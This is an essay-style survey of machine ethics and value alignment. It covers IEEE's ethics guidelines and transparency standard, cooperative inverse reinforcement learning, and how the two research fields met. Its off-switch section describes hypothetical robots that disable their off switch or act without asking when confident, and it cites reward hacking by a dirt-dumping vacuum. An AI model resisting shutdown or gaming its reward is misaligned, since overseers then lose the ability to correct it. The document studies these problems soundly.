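In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) give a reason to bind developers that applies however easy or hard the code is to change. A person can have their own motive to behave well, but a machine's motive comes from its designers, users and regulators. Even if nobody tampers with the robot, somebody chose what it maximises and can be asked to defend that choice.

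### Guidelines from 2010 to 2019

Efforts to guide designers had begun before Winfield built his robot. In 2010 the UK's research councils held a workshop, whose participants included Winfield, that produced five principles of robotics. These treat robots as products and place responsibility on humans. BS 8611, a British standard of 2016, gave designers a method for listing a robot's ethical hazards, such as deceiving its users, and assessing the risks much as engineers already do for physical hazards. In 2017 the 23 Asilomar principles followed from a conference held in California by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. They extend to long-term risks from highly capable AI, and one of them calls for value alignment. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the member governments of the OECD, a club of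 mostly rich countries, adopted their own principles.

The texts share much of their vocabulary but use it to mean different things. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) traces how the meaning of "transparency" changed. In the UK principles, it meant that users, especially vulnerable ones, should be able to tell that a robot is a machine. The European group defined it as a combination of traceability, explainability and communication. The OECD treated it as a way for people to understand and challenge a system's decisions. A toy robot with a visible metal face might satisfy the UK principle but not the European or OECD definitions.

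### Ethically Aligned Design

The longest of the decade's guidelines came from IEEE, an engineers' association with more than 420,000 members, whose standards include Wi-Fi. Committees of volunteers wrote it. Winfield co-chaired the committee on general principles, and in the Robohub article *Ethically Aligned Design* he describes a very demanding timetable of meetings, mostly by phone.

IEEE published the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016. More than a hundred experts contributed to the draft, which had eight sections and drew over 200 pages of comments. The second draft, outlined in IEEE's *Executive Summary*, appeared in December 2017. It added five sections, on subjects such as well-being and machines that respond to emotion, and drew over 300 more pages of comments. The 2019 edition turned "candidate recommendations" into recommendations, credited over a thousand experts,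 and listed twice as many principles as the first draft.

| Principle | What it requires of those who make or run a system | Added in |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect and protect internationally recognised rights | 2016 |
| Transparency | Make the basis of any decision discoverable | 2016 |
| Accountability | Provide a clear rationale for every decision | 2016 |
| Awareness of misuse | Guard against misuse | 2016 |
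| Well-being | Treat human well-being as a main measure of success | 2017 |
| Data agency | Let people access and control their data | 2019 |
| Effectiveness | Give evidence that the system does its job | 2019 |
| Competence | Specify the skills needed to run it safely, and have them | 2019 |

The 2019 edition, which IEEE's standards board endorsed, left out the chapters on autonomous weapons, extended reality and the safety of highly general AI "for timing reasons". Autonomous weapons are a bitterly disputed use of robots, and the 2016 draft had recommended meaningful human control of them.

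One chapter deals with machine ethics directly, by explaining how to build a community's norms into a machine. Its authors chose norms over values because nobody knows how to give a computer a structure that corresponds to "fairness", whereas norms show in how people behave. Developers can write them as instructions for a particular setting. "Do not stand too close" becomes a distance that the robot measures. The method has three steps, which developers repeat as the norms change:

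1. Identify the norms. Researchers study the community where the machine will work, which might be a single nursing home, and the tasks it will do there. They have to include vulnerable residents as well as the dominant group.
2. Implement them. The chapter leaves open whether to use top-down rules, bottom-up learning or a hybrid. The machine also needs ways to update its norms, for instance by asking people when it is unsure, and its developers should tell the community about changes.
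3. Evaluate the result. Developers decide in advance what will count as success, such as agreement between people and the machine on moral decisions, then check the machine's conduct against the community's norms.

A nursing home resident could decide how often a robot checks on her, but could not have it insult other residents, because the community's norms override hers. When norms conflict, the robot cannot simply halt, so developers have to find out how people rank the norms and build in a similar ranking.

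Basing a robot's norms on a study of what people do is more practical than asking it to apply Kant, but such a study cannot establish what people ought to do. A care home, for example, might habitually ignore residents with dementia. To address such cases, the chapter makes human rights a limit on which norms a machine may follow, and suggests that developers may sometimes have to persuade a community to accept a machine that departs from racist or sexist local practices. It recommends democratic processes for conflicts between a community and a manufacturer, but says it cannot describe them in detail, which leaves open who decides when the community is wrong.

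### From principles to standards

*Ethically Aligned Design* was also meant to lead to technical standards. IEEE had approved three projects by the end of 2016, eleven a year later and fourteen by 2019, numbered P7000 to P7013. The P marks a project, and IEEE drops it once the standard is finished. Their subjects range from privacy and algorithmic bias to systems that nudge people's behaviour.

P7001, on transparency, shows how a principle can become something to test. Winfield and colleagues define transparency as honest information, passed from a system or its designers to a particular person, about the causes of what the system did, in a form that the person can understand. Different people need different information, so the standard covers five groups:

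- A user should be able to find out what a care robot is doing and why. At a higher level she might ask what it would do if she fell.
- Members of the public should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested it, and at higher levels the source code.
- Accident investigators need a record of events like an aircraft's black box.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need all of this in a form they can interpret, and perhaps proof that the maker carried out an ethical risk assessment under BS 8611.

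Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Every level describes a property, and the assessor only has to decide whether the system demonstrably has it. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system already offered, while some higher levels depended on unfinished research, for instance into explaining neural networks. A buyer can also use the scale to specify what a new system must achieve.

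A robot can earn a high score without being good. The aggressive robot in the button game could earn one if its makers honestly documented the minus sign. But an inspector would then find the minus sign, which is better than having to trust the makers.

IEEE (2022) published the finished standard in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021, and anyone can read it for free. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents it alongside CertifAIEd, a certification programme that covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. The announcement names no product that meets the standard, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

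The series was still growing in 2026. IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, a list of one committee's projects, includes finished standards on machine-readable privacy terms (2025) and on AI companions that simulate empathy (2026). P7011, a project on rating the trustworthiness of news sources, remains unfinished at least seven years after it began. Between June and September 2026, IEEE SA (2026) approved a standard on AI literacy and a new project on safety and trust in people's relationships with robots at home and in schools.

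### Whether principles are enough

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of them. Justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were also common, but no principle appeared in all 84. The guidelines also differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out.

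In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that even real agreement on principles would not be enough to make AI ethical. Many of the guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, but medicine has supports that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe them duties, while a developer usually answers to an employer whose interests may conflict with the user's. Medicine also has standards of good conduct developed over a long professional history, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional penalties for violations.

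Standards supply some of the detail that ethical principles leave out. A developer who does not know what "be transparent" requires can look up the level of transparency that IEEE 7001 sets for accident investigators. Law can add penalties. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reports that the EU's AI Act has imposed transparency and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, and European standards to support the Act are being prepared.

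Mittelstadt's point about aims is harder to answer with standards and fines, because neither gives developers a duty to the people affected like the one a doctor has to patients. The law's coverage is also uneven. Its August 2025 duties include giving clearer information about how companies train their models, but meeting them would not show a nursing home resident why a robot woke her at three in the morning, the sort of question 7001 was written to address.

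## Values learned from people: the meeting with Russell's value alignment research

Most of the designs described so far depend on people writing down the right rules or scores in advance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people cannot do this reliably. One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the dirt it cleans up. Its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) uses this example to show that a machine can meet its formal requirements and still do something nobody wanted.

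Russell's alternative is a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what those preferences are. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), he calls human behaviour the best source of information about human values. People's requests are also evidence, but they can mislead. In an article by the Future of Life Institute, Russell says such a robot would have told King Midas that he did not really want everything turned to gold.

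### From watching people to cooperating with them

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome, and the program learns which actions bring the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the program instead observes someone's actions, assumes that they are optimal or nearly so, and infers the reward function that would explain them. A robot that sees a person make coffee every morning would infer that the person values coffee.

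*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) identifies two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to align a machine. First, a robot that learns from watching a person make coffee could start wanting coffee itself. The paper fixes this by making the human's reward the robot's permanent objective. Second, IRL treats the person as acting alone, and someone acting alone would simply make the coffee efficiently, which is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil would ask what the buttons do.

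Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) therefore describes the situation as a game with two players. The human knows θ, which determines the reward function, while the robot has only a probability for each value θ might take. On each turn both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. So the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it to the robot, although neither behavior is programmed in.

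In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the human slightly prefers paperclips.

| Human makes | Worth to her | Robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
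| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that initially considered every value of θ equally likely would learn from this only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04 at first but shows the robot that she is close to indifferent, and she ends up better off.

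People seem to teach in this way without being told to. In an experiment in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants chose ingredients with a robot partner that had to work out which recipe they wanted. They succeeded more often with a CIRL robot than with an IRL robot, and most preferred the CIRL robot. One participant described picking ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. The result supports the cooperative model, although a recipe is much easier to identify than a person's values.

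### Why an uncertain machine asks first

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would leave the switch enabled. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide.

Russell illustrated the answer in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with an AI assistant, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. In the example as *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) presents it, Rob assigns equal probability to every value from −40 to 60 that the booking could have for Alice.

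- If Rob books at once, the expected value is 10, the middle of the range.
- If Rob does nothing, the value is 0.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and the value is 0. The expected value of asking is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Asking is best because Alice will refuse whenever the outcome would be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally, as long as the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad and the human always chooses correctly. If the robot is certain about the action, it gains nothing by asking.

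People do not always choose correctly. In the same paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In the paper's model of a human who sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that was confident enough about its action did better to go ahead without permission.

This is close to the problem of the patient who refuses medication. Russell's robot would treat the refusal as evidence about what is good for the patient, and would give it less weight if he seemed confused. The Andersons' program also counted respect for his autonomy as a duty in itself. A defender of Russell could answer that most patients want to make their own decisions, so a robot that had learned their preferences would respect that preference too. But the robot would have to learn how much each patient cares about deciding for himself, and it may get this wrong.

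Neth also points out that Rob might mishear Alice. Suppose Rob is now fairly confident that she would like the hotel, and puts its value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Rob mishears just 2% of her answers, asking is worth only about 39.7, so Rob books without asking. In the original example, asking remains the better choice until Rob mishears about 31% of answers. A small rate of mishearing can therefore remove a confident machine's incentive to ask, even though the machine may be wrong.

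Neth also points out that the proof assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is sure that it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine designed to guard against worst cases might rationally avoid information that could mislead it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to people of limited rationality and finds that uncertainty is then necessary to keep the robot from disabling the switch, though the original toddler case shows that it may not be sufficient.

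### How the two fields met

Researchers in machine ethics and value alignment knew of each other's work by 2015. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote a research priorities document with input from a conference that year, and it became the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. They list machine ethics among their short-term topics in law and ethics, and under that heading they ask how a self-driving vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against a near-certain and large material cost. Elsewhere they cite Wallach and Allen's concern about the speed of moral computation.

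In January 2015 both groups attended a workshop on AI and ethics at the AAAI conference in Texas. A presenter's account, the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*, describes talks by the Andersons and by the team that had verified Winfield's consequence engine. Nate Soares and three co-authors had a paper there on corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction. Many participants preferred a machine that gave every option a single score over one with a separate ethical layer. But the account notes that a single-score machine might learn to avoid situations in which its trainer would make it choose a lower-scoring option, the problem Soares's group was studying.

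The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* then gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers. According to Futurism's *Elon Musk-Backed Future of Life Institute Gives Out $7 Million in Funding*, Russell was among them, with a project on how AI systems can learn from observation. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) lists $180,000 for Wallach. According to the summary of what appears to be Wallach's project, people working on parts of the problem were often unaware of complementary fields. The project proposed to bring them together in three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute.

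Russell co-edited the papers from the 2016 AAAI workshop, according to the index RankDBLP. The programme of AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017) lists the off-switch game and the Andersons' eldercare robot on the same day. It ended with a panel called "Value Alignment: what and how?", which included Russell and Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist who had just presented a critique of Russell's approach.

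In February 2018 AAAI and the computing society ACM held the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Its *Program Guide* (2018) lists Russell, Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor on the programme committee. The conference had one session on value alignment and another on machine ethics, but their topics overlapped. The value alignment session included a paper on using moral values to choose norms, and the machine ethics session included one with "value alignment" in its title. The two fields now shared a conference, although they still disagreed about what would make a machine safe or good.

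### Objections from both sides

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argued in 2013 that machine ethics was the wrong approach to advanced AI. He wanted researchers to work on confining such systems and proving them safe. Miles Brundage, who later helped organise the 2017 workshop, was less dismissive, but he doubted that machine ethics could guarantee good outcomes, because a machine might lack the knowledge or computing power to apply its ethics in a complicated world, and because ethics itself contains unresolved conflicts.

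Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reply that machines built for one kind of task avoid some of these risks. This defends a care robot reasonably well, but not the general-purpose systems that worried Yampolskiy. A better reply is that safety engineering also needs ethics. Russell and colleagues themselves wrote that to build a system that behaves well, people have to decide what good behaviour means in each area where it will work.

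Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that inverse reinforcement learning alone could not produce an ethical machine. Their first objection was that a machine that learns from bad behaviour will behave badly. They imagined a shopper who can buy or steal a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to him. Buying it gains him 30. Stealing it gains him 60, minus a penalty of 100 if he is caught. If the chance of being caught is below 30%, stealing gains him more on average, and a machine that infers its values from such shoppers will shoplift.

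CIRL avoids the simplest version of this problem because the robot does not adopt the human's desires as its own. But a robot that serves only the shoplifter would still help him steal. To avoid this, it would have to consider the shopkeeper's preferences too, but the game includes only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding a second person to future work.

Arnold and colleagues' second objection is that some norms depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot in a doorway should turn left if it has come from the kitchen and right if it has come from the laundry. If the robot's description of its situation includes only its current location, no reward function can capture this rule, because any reward function can be maximised by some policy that always takes the same action in the doorway. Such a policy is wrong half the time if the robot comes equally often from each room.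 Programmers could add the robot's history to the description, but if they added all of it, the robot would never be in the same situation twice and could not apply what it had learned. They would have to choose which parts of the past matter morally, and IRL provides no method for choosing.

Their third objection is about accountability. One carer may call a nurse for a person in pain, while another holds the person's hand. Both follow the same norm, but an observer who sees only the behaviour might think they have different values. People also expect an agent to give its reasons, say what it would have done in other circumstances, and accept correction on the spot. Arnold and colleagues think a machine can hardly do this unless it is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

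One proposed hybrid system represents norms in logic and uses reinforcement learning within the limits those norms set. In a demonstration, a program moves around a nine-square grid that contains two goals. The nearer goal is forbidden, even though it may carry a higher reward. The program considers only actions that break as few norms as possible and learns the best route to the other goal. People would not have to write every norm by hand, since a machine could learn some from spoken instructions or infer them from sequences of correct behaviour.

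This design handles accountability well, because an inspector can read the norm that ruled out an action. It does less to solve the problem of bad examples, since a machine can also infer a bad norm from a community that follows one. It also brings back Russell's original worry that people will write the wrong thing down. CIRL addresses part of the critique, because it lets people explain and the robot ask questions, which passive IRL does not.

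Wallach and Vallor took the case against value alignment further in a 2020 book chapter, arguing that terms such as "utility function" and "preference" have no ethical meaning in themselves, and that an advanced AI would be reliably safe only if it had something like virtue or moral character. Their point about preferences is fair, since preferences can be cruel or trivial. But a researcher can at least write down a reward function and test what a machine does with it, and no one had shown how to do the same for character.

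The question of whose values a machine should learn also remained open. At the 2018 conference, Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad reported on the Moral Machine, an online game that had collected 40 million decisions about self-driving car dilemmas from 3 million people. They found that the decisions differed substantially between groups of countries. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in 2020 that researchers should look for fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to find the one true morality. He also argued that the technical and moral parts of alignment depend on each other, so engineers cannot finish the technical part and leave the moral part to philosophers.

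### The field at the end of the decade

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues gives the best picture of what machine ethicists had built by 2020. They found 49 papers describing 48 systems explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations, and classified each by its moral theory, design and technology.

Logic was the most common technique, and only about 10% of the papers relied purely on learning. About a quarter combined more than one kind of moral theory, although Allen and colleagues had called for hybrids years before. No system used only virtue ethics, the approach closest to Wallach and Vallor's proposal. Over half the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest used tests or proofs in about equal numbers. Researchers had no shared benchmarks and often disagreed about the correct answer.

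The systems were also far from ready for use. Only 27% could process their input automatically, so in most cases people had to describe the situation in a form the program could handle. About 35% explained their output, and fewer than 17% let the user give feedback.

The figure for learning partly reflects how the researchers searched. They looked for papers that used terms such as "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "robot ethics". They did not search for "value alignment", and they excluded "Friendly AI", an older name for AI that is reliably good for people, because they regarded that work as theoretical. CIRL and the off-switch game are not among the 48 systems. The survey therefore shows that learning was uncommon in work labelled as machine ethics, but it gives little indication of how many people were trying to teach machines values.

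The survey still includes some of the alignment work. One example is a 2015 design by Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors on corrigibility, for an agent that learns its values and has no incentive to manipulate what it learns. Another is a 2016 system by David Abel and colleagues, from the workshop whose papers Russell co-edited. Their agent is not told which ethical utility function is correct and has to infer it from what it observes. In one test, it is not told whether baking a cake or killing people is right, and its best policy is to ask.

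Abel's system has much in common with Rob the hotel assistant, though the survey classifies it as machine ethics. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* identifies two limitations of the method. The designer has to make sure the agent can observe whatever matters ethically, and computing the best policy may be infeasible in a complicated setting.

### After 2020

The separation between the fields has partly continued. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, still take the explicit ethical agent as their main goal. They refer readers to a separate survey of AI alignment, which they say overlaps with their subject but pays less attention to ethics. Their list includes more data-based work, such as collections of moral judgements from the general public, than the 2020 survey did, but many of the systems they discuss are the logical and rule-based ones of the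 previous decade.

Meanwhile, AI safety researchers had taken over the name "machine ethics". *Safetywashing* (2024) uses it for benchmarks that check whether an AI system's outputs are ethically sound. The paper examines whether scores on such benchmarks mostly reflect a model's general capability, in which case a higher score would not be evidence of progress on safety. It concludes that this is not true of every area of machine ethics.

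The largest change came when developers began to train language models on written principles. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic described constitutional AI. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and these choices supply the reward for further training. In 2024 OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

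In Wallach and Allen's terms, these methods are hybrids, since people write the principles and the model learns how to apply them. Unlike the logical norms in Arnold and colleagues' hybrid, which can block an action outright, training on a principle only makes some answers more likely than others. These methods also differ from Russell's proposal, because the developer decides most of what the model should value before any user has said or done anything.
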